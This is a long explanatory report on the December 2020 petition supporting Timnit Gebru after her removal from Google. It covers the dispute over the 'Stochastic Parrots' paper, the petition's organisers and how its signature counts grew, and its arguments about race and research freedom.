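# The "Standing with Dr. Timnit Gebru" petition of December 2020

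## What happened between Timnit Gebru and Google?

On 3 December 2020, Google Walkout for Real Change, a group that grew out of a 2018 staff walkout at Google, posted the petition "Standing with Dr. Timnit Gebru" on the blogging platform Medium. The group was protesting Google's removal on 2 December of Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led the company's Ethical AI team. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 outside supporters had signed the petition by 15 December.

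Gebru was by then a leading critic of bias in AI and one of very few Black women in Google's research division. Simonite (2021) recounted in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that she grew up in Addis Ababa, fled the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea at 15, was admitted to the United States as a refugee, designed audio circuits at Apple, and earned a Stanford doctorate in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. In February 2018, while she worked at Microsoft, she and Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, published a study from the Gender Shades project. They tested commercial services that guess the gender of a face in a photograph. The services hardly ever misclassified white men but misclassified dark-skinned women as much as 35% of the time, a figure that BNN Bloomberg (2020) cited in its first report on her departure from Google. Microsoft's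 service was among those that did badly. A product manager there questioned her about the study, but nothing further came of it.

She had also started an email list for Black researchers in the field. At the main AI conference in 2016, she counted six Black people among 8,500 attendees, most of them already on her list. The list became Black in AI, a nonprofit that runs workshops and supports Black researchers. At its first workshop, in 2017, two senior Google researchers, Jeff Dean and Samy Bengio, suggested that she work with them.

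Gebru joined Google in September 2018 as co-leader of the Ethical AI team, which Margaret Mitchell had formed the year before. The team had about a dozen members, including social scientists. It mainly did research but also pressed for product changes. After one such effort, Gmail's suggested replies stopped assuming that an engineer was a "he". Gebru reported to Bengio, who reported to Megan Kacholia, a vice president (Fortune, 2021). Dean headed the research division.

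Gebru's relations with management were poor well before the dispute over the paper. She and Mitchell complained to Dean about the treatment of women, and in 2019 they helped circulate a document about it. One Google researcher told Simonite that Gebru's behaviour was "very far outside the norm", and recalled a heated quarrel on a mailing list that left some colleagues wary of her. Gebru agreed that the quarrel was heated but thought it had done some good. She told MIT Technology Review that her two years at the company had been "constant fighting" and that Bengio had protected her.

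### The paper and the order to withdraw it

In September 2020 Gebru asked Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything on the ethics of large language models, programs that learn to predict text from huge amounts of it. Bender had not, and the two decided to write something together. Their paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", had seven authors. In her lecture slides *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2021) named the other five as her student Angelina McMillan-Major and four Google researchers: Mitchell, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson. The subject mattered to Google because one such model, BERT, already helped to run its search engine.

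*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) reported no new experiments. It surveyed existing work and drew four warnings from it, which MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarised from a draft that Bender had supplied. The first was that training very large models takes a lot of energy and money, which favours wealthy organisations, while poorer communities bear more of the damage from climate change. The second was that text scraped from the internet contains racist and sexist language, in collections too large to document. The third was that work on ever bigger models draws effort away from systems that might understand language or that need less data. The fourth was that people readily mistake fluent output for the words of someone who means them. The published version described a language model as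 a "stochastic parrot", a system that strings words together by probability "without any reference to meaning". It advised researchers to collect only as much data as they had the budget to document.

On 19 November, the Thursday before Thanksgiving, Kacholia summoned Gebru to a video meeting at about two and a half hours' notice. Kacholia told her to either retract the paper or remove her name and those of her Google colleagues by 27 November. Gebru learned what the objections to the paper were only through Bengio. Kacholia gave him a document listing them and told him to read it to Gebru without sending it. According to Gebru's recollection and the notes she made at the time, which Simonite drew on, the document contained no requests for specific edits. Its criticisms were that the paper treated its topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture. It also included the claim that Google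 had engineered its own uses of the technology to avoid the problems the paper described.

Gebru spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page reply, which she titled "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google" because she still did not know who her critics were. She sent it that Friday, hoping it would open a conversation. On Monday 30 November, Kacholia replied, asking Gebru to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or removed the names.

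### Two emails and a dismissal

On Tuesday 1 December Gebru sent two emails. One went to Kacholia and set out her conditions. According to Simonite, Gebru would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent review for future research. Otherwise she would leave, once she had had time to make sure her team was stable. Android Central's *Google's latest AI ethics controversy is a product of its own hubris* gave a slightly different list, in which Gebru asked for the identity of whoever had called for the retraction, meetings between management and the Ethical AI team, and a clear statement of what research Google would accept.

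The other email went to "Brain Women and Allies", an internal list at Google Brain, the AI lab her team belonged to. Platformer published the full text in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Gebru told her colleagues to "stop writing your documents because it doesn't make a difference". She argued that managers faced no consequences for failing to hire women, and that people who spoke up for under-represented groups made their own lives worse. She then described what had happened to the paper, without giving its title, as an example of how the company silenced people like her. She suggested that anyone who wanted change should work on holding leaders accountable and think about outside pressure, such as the pressure the Congressional Black Caucus had applied over diversity figures.

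Gebru was on holiday in Austin, Texas, on the evening of Wednesday 2 December when one of her staff messaged to ask whether she had resigned. In her personal inbox she found an email from Kacholia, who wrote that Google could not agree to her conditions and that the end of her employment "should happen faster than your email reflects". Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru* quoted Kacholia's reason, which was that parts of Gebru's message to the list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". The company had already shut Gebru out of her work account. That night she announced on Twitter that Google had fired her.

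### What Dean said about the review

Dean gave the company's side in an email to staff the next morning, the day the petition appeared. Much of it concerned publication review, the internal approval that every Google researcher needs before submitting a paper outside the company. The standard review is meant to stop researchers from accidentally disclosing trade secrets, according to The Verge Today (2020). Dean described a more ambitious process, in which reviewers need two weeks and often ask for changes or find a paper unsuitable. MIT Technology Review quoted him as saying that Google aimed "to rival peer-reviewed journals" in rigour.

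Dean objected that the authors had shared the paper one day before the conference deadline and submitted it without waiting for comments. He also said that a team from several parts of the company later read it and found that it "ignored too much relevant research". He cited newer work on making large models more energy-efficient and on reducing their bias.

The complaint about timing is weaker than it looks. In his own email, which Platformer printed beneath Gebru's, Dean acknowledged that somebody had approved the paper for submission, though he did not say who. The authors therefore had clearance, even if Dean thought it came too soon. The paper was also no surprise to Google. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about it before she began, and that more than 30 researchers had received a draft. Simonite found that she had also told Dean about it in October,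 and that he had replied he would learn from reading it.

The draft that MIT Technology Review read had 128 references. It mentioned attempts to shrink models and measure their bias, but argued that these had not gone far enough. Dean may still have been right that it left out newer work, and Bender said she was "very open" to adding references. But such a gap is normally a reason to revise a paper, and Gebru had asked to discuss revising it. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that reviewers had always checked his own submissions for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review". Gebru's team disputed Dean's description of the process at greater length in an open letter of 7 December.

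The conference's reviewers accepted the paper, and its authors presented it on 10 March 2021, as UW News announced in *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (2021). The authors had revised the paper since November, so its acceptance does not settle whether the November draft had flaws, but it does make it hard to argue that the work could not be fixed. The published version named four authors, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell", an obvious pseudonym for Mitchell, whom Google had dismissed in February. Bender and colleagues explained in the acknowledgements that an employer had required some of the seven authors to remove their names.

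### Resigned or fired?

Google has always said that Gebru resigned. According to Dean, she set conditions for staying and wrote that she would "leave Google and work on an end date" if the company did not meet them. He concluded, "We accept and respect her decision to resign".

Gebru denied having made any such decision. *Black Lives Apparently Don't Matter*, by alphabetworkers, quotes her tweet, taken from Business Insider: "I hadn't resigned — I had asked for simple conditions first". The Next Web reported that she had set conditions for taking her name off the paper and had said that she would "work on a last date" if Google refused them. She expected to discuss this when she came back from holiday.

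Gebru's email to Kacholia would settle the wording, but it was not among the emails Platformer printed, and Data Center Dynamics noted at the time that it remained unpublished. Her offer to Kacholia is known only from paraphrase and short quotations. VentureBeat observed that her email to the list did not mention resigning.

Both sides say that Gebru set conditions, said she would resign if Google rejected them, and did not propose to leave immediately. *Google ethics researcher's departure renews worries the company is silencing whistleblowers* (Kahn, 2020) summarises a Bloomberg News interview in which she described the offer in much the same way, saying that if the company would not address her concerns, she would resign and leave after a transition period.

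On those facts Google's reading is not absurd. An employee who says "meet these terms or I will leave" gives the employer a choice, and Google chose not to meet the terms. Jerry Hildenbrand argued in the Android Central piece that a company has a right to treat a list of demands as a resignation letter, although he thought these particular demands would have done Google good. The timing weakens Google's reading, because Gebru had offered to negotiate a date and Kacholia set one without her. Kacholia's reason for the hurry was Gebru's conduct in a different email, to different people, rather than the conditions, and misconduct is a reason for dismissing someone. Google treated a conditional offer to leave as notice, then removed the notice period as a penalty. Dean's email to staff left out the penalty. He mentioned the message to the list only to regret that it had told hundreds of people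 to stop work on diversity programmes, a loose summary of its advice to stop writing documents and try outside pressure.

It is also unclear who made the decisions. Dean wrote that he and Kacholia had made the final decision about the paper, but he did not say who had decided that Gebru must go that night. Gebru blamed him on Twitter, but two weeks later she told MIT Technology Review that she could not imagine him initiating her removal and was surprised that he had even signed off on it. Simonite, after six months, could not establish who had wanted the paper stopped, or why. Some people at Google suspected commercial concerns, since research tended to meet more resistance as it came closer to search and advertising. Others suspected a rival internal group that thought Gebru's team was intruding on its area of work. Google told Simonite that managers had held back their criticisms partly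 because they feared Gebru would spread them around the company. When Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised to staff a week after her removal, he wrote that she had "left Google unhappily", which could describe either a resignation or a firing.

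## Who organised the petition, and who signed it?

The group that posted the petition took its name from a protest two years earlier. At 11:10 a.m. local time on 1 November 2018, Google staff began walking out of offices in 50 cities. The New York Times had just reported that Google paid Andy Rubin, a co-founder of Android, $90 million when he left, although the company had found a sexual misconduct claim against him credible. Claire Stapleton, who worked at YouTube, wrote to an internal women's email list suggesting that its members do something about it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *How the Google walkout transformed tech workers into activists* (2019). She and some colleagues gathered their complaints and demands in a shared document, and the walkout followed within days. Some people joined for other reasons. VentureBeat (2019) mentioned Maven, Google's AI work for the US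 military, and Dragonfly, its project to bring a search engine to China.

The organisers put the turnout at more than 20,000, a number that most later accounts repeat. Fortune (2018) calculated that this was about 20% of Google's employees. That percentage is too high, because the organisers counted contractors among the marchers but the employee total excluded them. Temporary and contract workers made up more than half of Google's workforce, according to the Los Angeles Times, so the true share was probably nearer a tenth. The turnout was still unusually large for a company whose staff had rarely protested in public.

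The Los Angeles Times' *The Google walkout* (2019) compared the organisers' five demands with Google's response a year later. The organisers made the most progress on forced arbitration, the rule that sent employees' legal claims to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Google first made arbitration optional for individual cases of sexual harassment and assault, and in February 2019 for all full-time employees, but the protesters had wanted the change to cover contractors as well. Google also agreed that employees could take a colleague into meetings with human resources, though nobody could act as a companion more than twice a year. The protesters asked for a public report on sexual harassment, and Google promised an internal one. They also asked for an anonymous way to report misconduct, and Google said it would look into its process. Google did not agree to release pay data by race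 and gender, have the chief diversity officer report to the chief executive, or give employees a seat on the board.

In April 2019 two of the organisers, Stapleton and Meredith Whittaker, accused Google of punishing them for their activism. Kowitt (2019) reported on their internal letter in *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts*. Stapleton said Google had demoted her, and Whittaker, who ran Google Open Research, said her role would change drastically. Google told Fortune (2019) that it prohibited retaliation and investigated every allegation. It later told the Los Angeles Times that it did not discuss individual cases and that it often reassigned staff as the business changed. Both women left that summer. Whittaker was the fourth of the seven core organisers to resign, according to a Wired report that Towson University excerpted in 2019.

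Five current and former employees told the Los Angeles Times that the organisers had disagreed about what to do next and had split into separate campaigns. One group lobbied Congress to ban forced arbitration across the United States. Another campaigned for contract workers and helped those in Pittsburgh who voted to unionise. A third accompanied colleagues to meetings with human resources about their complaints. Some full-time employees began to talk about a union of their own.

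The original name survived mainly on Medium and Twitter accounts that had an audience. Whittaker's farewell note appeared on the Medium account, as Boing Boing noted. In a statement republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the group attacked Google for asking the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law, to roll back protections for organising. In November 2019, Google fired four employees who were active in organising. The group called this "classic union-busting dressed up in tech industry jargon", in a post quoted by Common Dreams' *'This Is Meant to Scare Workers'* (2019).

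The labour board investigated Google's treatment of organisers and filed a complaint on 2 December 2020, the day Google removed Gebru. CNBC's *Thousands petition Google for more answers on departed researcher* (2020) reported that the board accused Google of spying on employees, stopping them from sharing grievances and retaliating against them. Data Center Dynamics reported that the case concerned the firing of two employees and would go before an administrative judge. The complaint had nothing to do with Gebru, and no judge had yet ruled on it. But the petitioners called her removal a "retaliatory firing", and reporters could point to a federal agency that had just accused Google of retaliation in other cases.

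### Who ran the accounts in 2020?

Press descriptions of the group were vague. Good Morning America, reporting on the 2019 firings, said it represented employees organising at the company. According to Desmond's *Google Wades Into Controversy with Dismissal of AI Ethicist Timnit Gebru* (2020), Bloomberg called it a "Google protest group". Silicon UK's *Support Grows For ‘Fired’ Google AI Expert* was more specific and described the Twitter account as run by current and former employees, but gave no source.

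Bruce Hahne, a former Google employee who writes the alphabetworkers newsletter, judged in *Google's targeted firing of Timnit Gebru* (2020) that former staff rather than current employees "almost certainly" ran the Twitter account, which had about 9,500 followers, and had organised the petition too. He offered no direct evidence, but said he knew of no public statement of solidarity from any labour group, women's group or group for people of colour inside Google. His guess is plausible, since most of the core organisers had left by then and Google could not fire a former employee for posting.

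The signing instructions, which Hahne reproduced, suggest that former staff did not organise the petition alone. They directed Googlers to a "go link", a short address that works on Google's internal network, so somebody with access to that network must have set it up. More than 200 Googlers signed on the first evening, which also suggests that people were passing the petition around inside the company. Silicon UK's description therefore fits the evidence best. Former employees may well have controlled the accounts, but at least one person still at Google very probably helped. None of these writers named an individual organiser, and after what happened to Stapleton and Whittaker, anyone still employed there had reason enough to stay anonymous.

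### How people signed

To sign, outsiders had to send an email with the subject line "support" to a Gmail address. The organisers asked them to use an institutional address if they could, and to give their name and affiliation as they wanted them listed.

The internal link kept the general public out of the Googler count, although it may have let in contractors with access to the network. People outside the company could not inspect the internal signing process. The outside count relied on whoever read the inbox to screen signatures. An institutional address was "preferred" but not required, so someone could have invented an affiliation. The main check was that names appeared on a list, where colleagues could spot a false one.

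Google was best placed to check how many Googlers had signed, but it declined CNBC's request for comment on the petition, so the totals are the organisers' own. Nothing in the reporting suggests that the organisers inflated them, though a list of several thousand names could easily include a few mistaken or duplicate entries.

### How the count grew

Journalists copied the totals at different times, so most of the counts can be dated by comparing their reports. The number of Googlers who had signed rose quickly on the first evening, Thursday 3 December. The version of an NPR story carried by KUNC (2020) reported more than 200, and a later version on RallyPoint reported more than 400. Data Center Dynamics' count of 415 Googlers and 521 people outside Google fits the later version.

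The next morning, Kahn (2020), in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*, reported more than 1,400 signatures, nearly 600 of them from Google. That matches the exact figures in TechTarget's *Hundreds support former Google AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru* (2020), and Dice (2020) gave the same number of Google employees for 4 December. CNBC's figures, from that afternoon, agree with an AFP report in The Vibes, *Backlash at Google over black researcher's firing* (2020), which counted more than 1,000 Google employees among nearly 2,500 names.

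The fourth count is harder to date because its source, Paul's *Thousands of Google Employees Back Fired AI Researcher in Open Letter*, is undated. Paul reported signatures from more than 1,600 Googlers and 2,512 outsiders. That total is higher than the nearly 3,300 names in a later AFP report, which The Jakarta Post (2020) published on Monday 7 December, and lower than the 4,500 that Silicon UK reported after that day. The fifth count comes from People of Color in Tech's *#ISupportTimnit* (2020), dated 10 December. Desmond's article repeated the same figures on 30 December, when they were well out of date.

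| Date in 2020 | Googlers | Outside supporters | Total | Googler share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 December, evening | 415 | 521 | 936 | 44% |
| 4 December, morning | 591 | 823 | 1,414 | 42% |
| 4 December, afternoon | 1,078 | 1,413 | 2,491 | 43% |
| Between 5 and 8 December | over 1,600 | 2,512 | over 4,100 | about 39% |
| 10 December | 2,278 | 3,114 | 5,392 | 42% |
| Mid-December | 2,695 | 4,302 | 6,997 | 39% |

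The last row is the final count. MIT Technology Review's rounded figures show that the petition had almost reached that count by 15 December, and The Verge Today still reported 2,695 employees in February 2021. The petition therefore gained nearly all its signatures in under two weeks. Google's own staff signed especially quickly, and 40% of those who ever signed had done so by the first Friday afternoon. After 10 December, about three-quarters of the new signatures came from people outside Google.

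Press coverage helped, though it is hard to say how much. Hahne described three waves of articles. The first followed Gebru's own announcement, the second came after Platformer published her email to colleagues, and the petition set off the third. The petition also gave sympathetic readers something easy to do. The rising count then became news itself, and by 4 December the Guardian had a headline about more than 1,200 Google workers condemning the firing. Some headlines overstated the count. Paul's headline had "thousands" of Google employees, but the figure in his article was 1,600.

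Coverage probably mattered more for outsiders than for Googlers, many of whom could have heard about the petition from colleagues on the first night. The later shift towards outside signatories fits that explanation, but it also fits the simpler explanation that most Googlers who wanted to sign had already done so.

### Who signed?

Some of the Google employees who signed had a direct stake in the dispute. Data Center Dynamics named Alex Hanna, a researcher who reported to Gebru, and Mark Díaz, one of the paper's seven authors. Both had already criticised management on Twitter. Hanna wrote that it was "incredibly wild" to learn from a vice president that her boss had resigned when her boss had not.

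Academics were prominent among the signatories from outside Google. The Stanford Daily's *In solidarity with Dr. Timnit Gebru* (2020), an opinion piece by two students, named two from Stanford: the computer scientist Dan Jurafsky and Marietje Schaake, who directed international policy at its Cyber Policy Center. The students wanted more of the university's leading figures to speak up, and pointed out that Google was one of Stanford's close partners. CNBC also found researchers from Harvard and MIT on the list, along with staff of Netflix, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. Silicon UK also reported signatories from Facebook and several scientists from DeepMind, the London AI lab owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. The DeepMind scientists were criticising a company under the same ownership as their own, which was a bigger step than criticising a competitor.

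Other well-known people supported Gebru publicly, but that does not mean they signed the petition. Sherrilyn Ifill, who led the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, called the affair "absolutely infuriating" on Twitter. Joy Buolamwini, Gebru's co-author on the face analysis study, told reporters that the firing damaged Google's credibility on AI ethics. The press often quoted such statements alongside the petition, which can make the list of signatories seem more prominent than the named signatories alone would suggest.

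### Was that a lot of people?

Alphabet had 135,301 employees at the end of 2020, according to its annual report. The 2,695 Googlers who signed were about 2% of that total, and a slightly larger share of Google's own staff, since the total includes Alphabet's other companies. About seven times as many people had joined the 2018 walkout, by its organisers' estimate, but they did not have to put their names on a list.

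The best-known earlier petition at Google was the 2018 letter against Project Maven, which more than 3,100 employees had signed when the New York Times published it that April. That was nearly 4% of Alphabet's workforce, then a little over 80,000, and about twice the share that signed for Gebru. However, the Maven letter was about whether Google should work on warfare at all, and any employee might have a view on that. The 2020 petition concerned one researcher and the rules for publishing papers, which most Google staff never deal with.

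Most other staff petitions at Google have been smaller. In November 2019, 1,100 employees asked the company to publish a climate plan and stop working with the oil and gas industry. *Google workers hit back at CEO over layoffs* (Solon, 2023) reported that almost 1,400 Alphabet employees had signed a petition about the company's decision to cut 12,000 jobs. In February 2026, more than 900 signed a petition against contracts with US immigration agencies, according to *Google Employees Call on Company to End ICE, CBP Contracts* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

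A later petition drew more Googlers. On 16 July 2026, members of the Alphabet Workers Union delivered a demand for protection against layoffs with 4,500 employee signatures, as KQED reported in *4,500 Google Employees Demand Job Security Amid Big Tech Layoffs* (2026). Alphabet by then had more than 190,000 employees, so the share who signed was about 2.4%, not far above the 2020 figure. According to the Alphabet Workers Union's *Googlers for Job Security*, the union launched the campaign inside Google on 7 January 2025 with just over 400 signatures, about as many as the Gebru petition collected from Googlers on its first evening. The union spent 18 months building support for a petition about employees' own jobs, while the 2020 organisers got 2,695 Googlers to sign for a colleague in less than two weeks.

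## What did the petition demand, and how did it argue its case?

The signatories backed three demands about research and how Google explained its decisions. Students later copied the wording in full into *Stop the Tech-Talent Pipeline!*, a pledge by No Tech For Tyrants not to work for Google.

The petitioners wanted Dean, Kacholia and everyone else involved in the decision to meet the Ethical AI team and explain how they had come to reject the paper. Anyone on the team could have told whether Google had complied by whether the meeting took place. At the meeting, the team would also have learned who had objected to the paper, which Google had refused to tell Gebru. But the petitioners asked only for an account of the process, so the managers could have met this demand without changing the decision.

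They also demanded "transparency to the broader public", particularly Google's users and academic researchers, about the order to withdraw the paper. They did not say how much explanation would be enough. Dean had put his email to staff online by 4 December, according to MIT Technology Review, and he gave his reasons at greater length in a public statement. Google could argue that this met the demand, but Dean did not name the people who had judged the paper.

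The last demand was for Google Research to make "an unequivocal commitment to research integrity and academic freedom". The petitioners wanted it to strengthen its Research Philosophy, the public statement of how it conducts research, and to provide clear guidelines on how it would review papers. Guidelines are easier to check than academic freedom, which would have required Google to give up its power to stop a paper, or at least say when it would use it. Google's website already promised its scientists "substantial" freedom, as Dave and Dastin reported for Reuters later that month, but the petitioners wanted a promise without that qualification.

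They based this demand partly on the AI Principles, the commitments Google published in 2018. According to ITPro's *Fired female Google AI scientist claims she was 'constantly dehumanized'*, Google promised that its AI applications would avoid unfair bias, be accountable and meet high standards of scientific excellence. A paper about bias in language models was arguably the kind of research Google needed to keep that promise. Dean seems to have thought much the same, as Simonite reported that in October he wrote in Gebru's annual review that she should work with other teams on making language software "consistent with our AI Principles".

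Much of what the petition demanded was similar to the conditions Gebru had set, which Google had just rejected. The main addition was the demand for a public explanation.

The petitioners did not ask Google to reinstate Gebru, apologise to her, change how it hired and paid people, or even let the paper appear under its authors' names. The same group had demanded pay data and a board seat for employees in 2018, so it was willing to raise working conditions. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Google silences and then fires a Black artificial-intelligence expert* (2020) wrongly described a petition "calling for her to be reinstated". The Ethical AI team did ask for that in its letter to management on 16 December, six days after the article came out.

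### The argument about race

The organisers posted the petition with the hashtags #ISupportTimnit, which Gebru's supporters were already using on Twitter, and #BelieveBlackWomen. The second adapts "believe women", a slogan of the MeToo movement, whose supporters argued that institutions too readily dismissed women who reported sexual harassment. Adding "Black" refers to the disbelief that Black women also face because of their race. The slogan suited a dispute in which Gebru, a Black woman, said that Google had fired her and a senior vice president said that she had resigned.

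The petitioners described Gebru as one of very few Black women among Google's research scientists, and supported this with a figure they at first got wrong. The early text, which TechTarget quoted, said that Google had "a dismal 1.6% Black employees overall". A few days later Paul quoted a corrected version, "1.6% Black women employees overall". In Google's 2020 diversity report, which Kahn cited, Black women made up 1.6% of the company's US workforce and all Black employees made up 3.4%, so the first version understated Black employment by more than half. The corrected version still said "overall", although the figure covered only the United States.

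The mistake does not weaken the argument much. Black women make up about 7% of the US population, so they were underrepresented at Google even by the correct figure, and the company reported that the rate at which they left had risen over the previous year. But their low share of the workforce is not evidence of why Google removed Gebru.

The petitioners relied on a list of charges, writing that Gebru had faced "defensiveness, racism, gaslighting, research censorship, and now a retaliatory firing". Gaslighting means making people doubt their own perception of events. The longest extract from the petition, in Heavy's *A Top Google AI Researcher Says She Was Fired Because of Email*, describes no specific incident of racism or gaslighting.

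Gebru had described one in her email to colleagues, which Platformer published. She wrote that Google had backed off in a legal dispute only after lawyers for her and a colleague threatened to sue, and that the next day she received an "impact award". She called this "pure gaslighting". Simonite reported what appears to be the same dispute. Gebru and another woman had warned Dean that a male researcher had previously been accused of sexual harassment. After he left Google, his lawyers accused the two women of defamation, and Google's lawyers advised them to hire their own. Google told Bloomberg that it had started investigating the man as soon as it received reports about him.

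That episode is evidence of how Google treated women who reported harassment, and only indirectly of how it treated Black employees. Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* drew on more than a dozen current and former employees and academic researchers, who described at least two years of disputes over how Google handled allegations of harassment, racism and sexism. The petitioners' grievance therefore predated Gebru's departure.

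It is harder to establish whether Gebru's race affected the decision to remove her. Ifeoma Ozoma, a friend of hers who had worked at Google, said in the NPR story on KUNC that Google would not have let a white man go for similar behaviour. Testing that claim would require a comparison with a white man who had set similar conditions and sent a similar email. The journalist Julia Carrie Wong, whom CJR quoted, drew a comparison with Andy Rubin, whose $90 million payoff had set off the 2018 walkout. The contrast is ugly, but the cases are too different to isolate the effect of race.

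The petitioners also warned colleagues that the firing "heralds danger for people working for ethical and just AI", especially Black people and other people of colour. Whatever Google's managers intended, if a Black researcher as prominent as Gebru could lose her job in a day, others could reasonably conclude that it was risky to speak up. One Google researcher who had followed her work on diversity told Simonite that the news made them think "maybe things aren't going to change so easily".

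### The argument about research freedom

The petitioners also argued that Google had reviewed and approved the paper "through standard processes", and that nearly two months later its leaders decided to censor it "without warning or cause". They concluded that the firing had "overthrown a working understanding of what kind of research Google will permit". Researchers who had been able to treat approval as permission to publish could no longer be sure that it was final.

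The petitioners then argued that this mattered outside the company, because Google used language models in many of its products and its users had an interest in knowing the risks. According to The Swaddle, they called Gebru one of the few people working from the inside to resist the "incursion of powerful and biased technologies into our daily lives", and described this as "a public service".

The petitioners overstated parts of their case. "Without cause" is too strong, because Bengio had read Gebru a list of criticisms. They also wrote that executives had told Gebru "her termination was immediate", but Kacholia wrote in an email reproduced by Heavy that Google was "accepting your resignation immediately". In Heavy's extract, the petitioners denied that Gebru had chosen to resign but did not mention that she had offered to leave if Google refused her conditions.

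The claim of "unprecedented research censorship" is doubtful too. Simonite found that Google had held up its first paper on fairness in machine learning for months while managers debated whether to enter the subject publicly. Mitchell's first paper there, on detecting smiles, required several meetings with lawyers about how it discussed race and gender. Researchers told him that AI papers often met such resistance, but that they could usually resolve the objections. Gebru's case seems to have been unusual because managers ordered the paper withdrawn after it had been approved and would not discuss changes.

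The charge of retaliation is better supported. Kacholia attributed the haste to an email in which Gebru complained about discrimination and the handling of her paper. Google could answer that it objected to a manager telling people to stop their work, not to her complaints. But the two are hard to separate, because her complaints were the reason she told people to stop.

The petitioners linked the issues of race and research in their account of this supposed retaliation. They wrote that Gebru had asked Google's leaders to answer both for censoring the paper and for their "lackluster stand on discriminatory and harassing workplace conditions", and that Google had then fired her. Gebru had made the same link a week before she left, in a tweet quoted by Gizmodo that complained of "privileged White men trying to squash research by marginalised communities for marginalised communities". The paper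 warned that language models would reproduce racist and sexist text, so anyone who accepted her view would think that suppressing it harmed marginalised people as well as Gebru herself.

Yet the petitioners proposed remedies only for the research. One possible justification comes from a tweet by Nicolas Le Roux, the Google researcher in Montreal, quoted in Information Age's *Google sacks AI expert over research paper*. He wrote that "the easiest way to discriminate is to make stringent rules" and then choose when and for whom to enforce them. If he was right, clear guidelines would also make it harder to treat Black researchers unfairly in publication review, though they wouldn't address pay, promotion or harassment.

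### Did Google treat this paper differently?

On 7 December Google Walkout for Real Change published a statement by Gebru's colleagues that tried to show this kind of selective enforcement. According to VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020), they said that nearly 30 colleagues had assessed the paper before it entered PubApprove, Google's internal approval system, where a subject expert and Bengio approved it. They also said that Google's leaders later gave the authors no chance to revise it, although the deadline for the final conference version was more than a month away.

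The colleagues also used data to answer Dean's complaint that the authors had given one day's notice instead of two weeks. Dean was right about the one day. According to Vice, Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October and received approval the next day. But the colleagues had looked at data on other papers and found that most reviews and approvals took place right before the deadline, and 41% after it. If "most" means more than half, fewer than one paper in ten finished the process earlier.

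The colleagues took these figures from internal data, so outsiders could not check them. If they are accurate, Google did not normally enforce a two-week rule, and Dean's complaint about timing cannot explain why it stopped this paper. The figures are weaker evidence of racial discrimination because, as Vice reported them, they compared this paper with Google's papers in general, not papers by Black authors with papers by white ones. Google might equally have singled this one out because it criticised a technology used in search.

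Besides the missing research, Dean criticized the paper's quality. In a public statement that Information Age quoted, he said that highlighting risks without showing how to understand and mitigate them "misses the mark". This is a fair standard for an engineering paper, but the published version did contain advice. Bender and colleagues recommended weighing the environmental and financial costs first, documenting data carefully, checking before development whether a project suited the people it would affect, and looking beyond ever larger models. Much of this advice concerned what to build and whether to build it, while Dean wanted more about fixing the models that companies were already building. Part of the disagreement was therefore about the paper's purpose.

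Other readers also found the paper unbalanced. When Tech Brew (2021) raised this objection with Bender, she said it was surprising, "since so much work in this area only focuses on the benefits". She made an exception for OpenAI, which she said had put a lot of thought into the possible harms. Her reply is a reasonable defence of a survey of risks, but it does not answer Dean's point that the paper left out work on reducing them.

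Desmond reported that Julien Cornebise, a researcher at University College London who had read a draft, called it "very solid and well-researched". He could not see what in it would cause an uproar in any laboratory. *Stochastic parrots*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, similarly said that the published version "should not really have ruffled any feathers". These opinions make Google's reaction look excessive. They are also a little hard to reconcile with the idea that Google was suppressing dangerous findings, because the paper was mostly a survey of published work.

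Pedro Domingos, a retired computer scientist at the University of Washington, published the most outspoken defence of Google, though it had little to do with the paper. He tweeted that Gebru had not been fired and "was creating a toxic environment within Google AI", according to GeekWire. His former department criticised him for "belittling individuals" in a wider argument about AI ethics and for calling people "deranged". Domingos accused it of "cowering before the Twitter mob". Some people at Google found Gebru difficult to work with, but that would not explain why the company refused to let her revise a paper. Simonite found that even people who thought she had behaved badly for a corporate researcher considered Google's response "ham-handed".

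### Was it censorship?

An employer can normally decide what its staff publish about their work, since it may want to protect trade secrets or its reputation, and on a strict view Google owed nobody outside the company an explanation. Google also did not try to stop the paper from being published. Kacholia had given the authors the option of removing the Google employees' names, and Bender and her student could still have published it. The petitioners left this option out when they demanded an explanation of the order to "withdraw" the research.

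Under that option, the public could still have read the arguments, but would not have known that some of Google's own experts agreed with them. Those experts would also have lost credit for their work. "Censorship" is a fair word for this if it includes an employer stopping people from speaking under their own names, but it is misleading if it suggests that Google could have kept the ideas secret.

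Google's stronger critics objected that it had led people to expect academic freedom, though they did not dispute its power to block a paper. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote to Dean on Twitter that she had often heard from Googlers that the review mainly protected intellectual property and that they "essentially had academic freedom". If the paper was weak, she asked, why not trust academic review, "Or just respond?" Inside Higher Ed quoted the exchange. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg soon published his objections to the final version in *A criticism of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots"* (Goldberg, 2021), where anyone could answer them, and Google had plenty of researchers who could have done the same.

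Stopping the paper also gave people a reason to doubt the papers Google did release. Ali Alkhatib, a research fellow at the University of San Francisco, wrote that he could no longer be confident that no one at Google had "carefully pruned" any radical recommendations from them. Simonite reported that Mitchell, while trying to save the paper, had already told executives that publishing it would support the case that Google could police itself.

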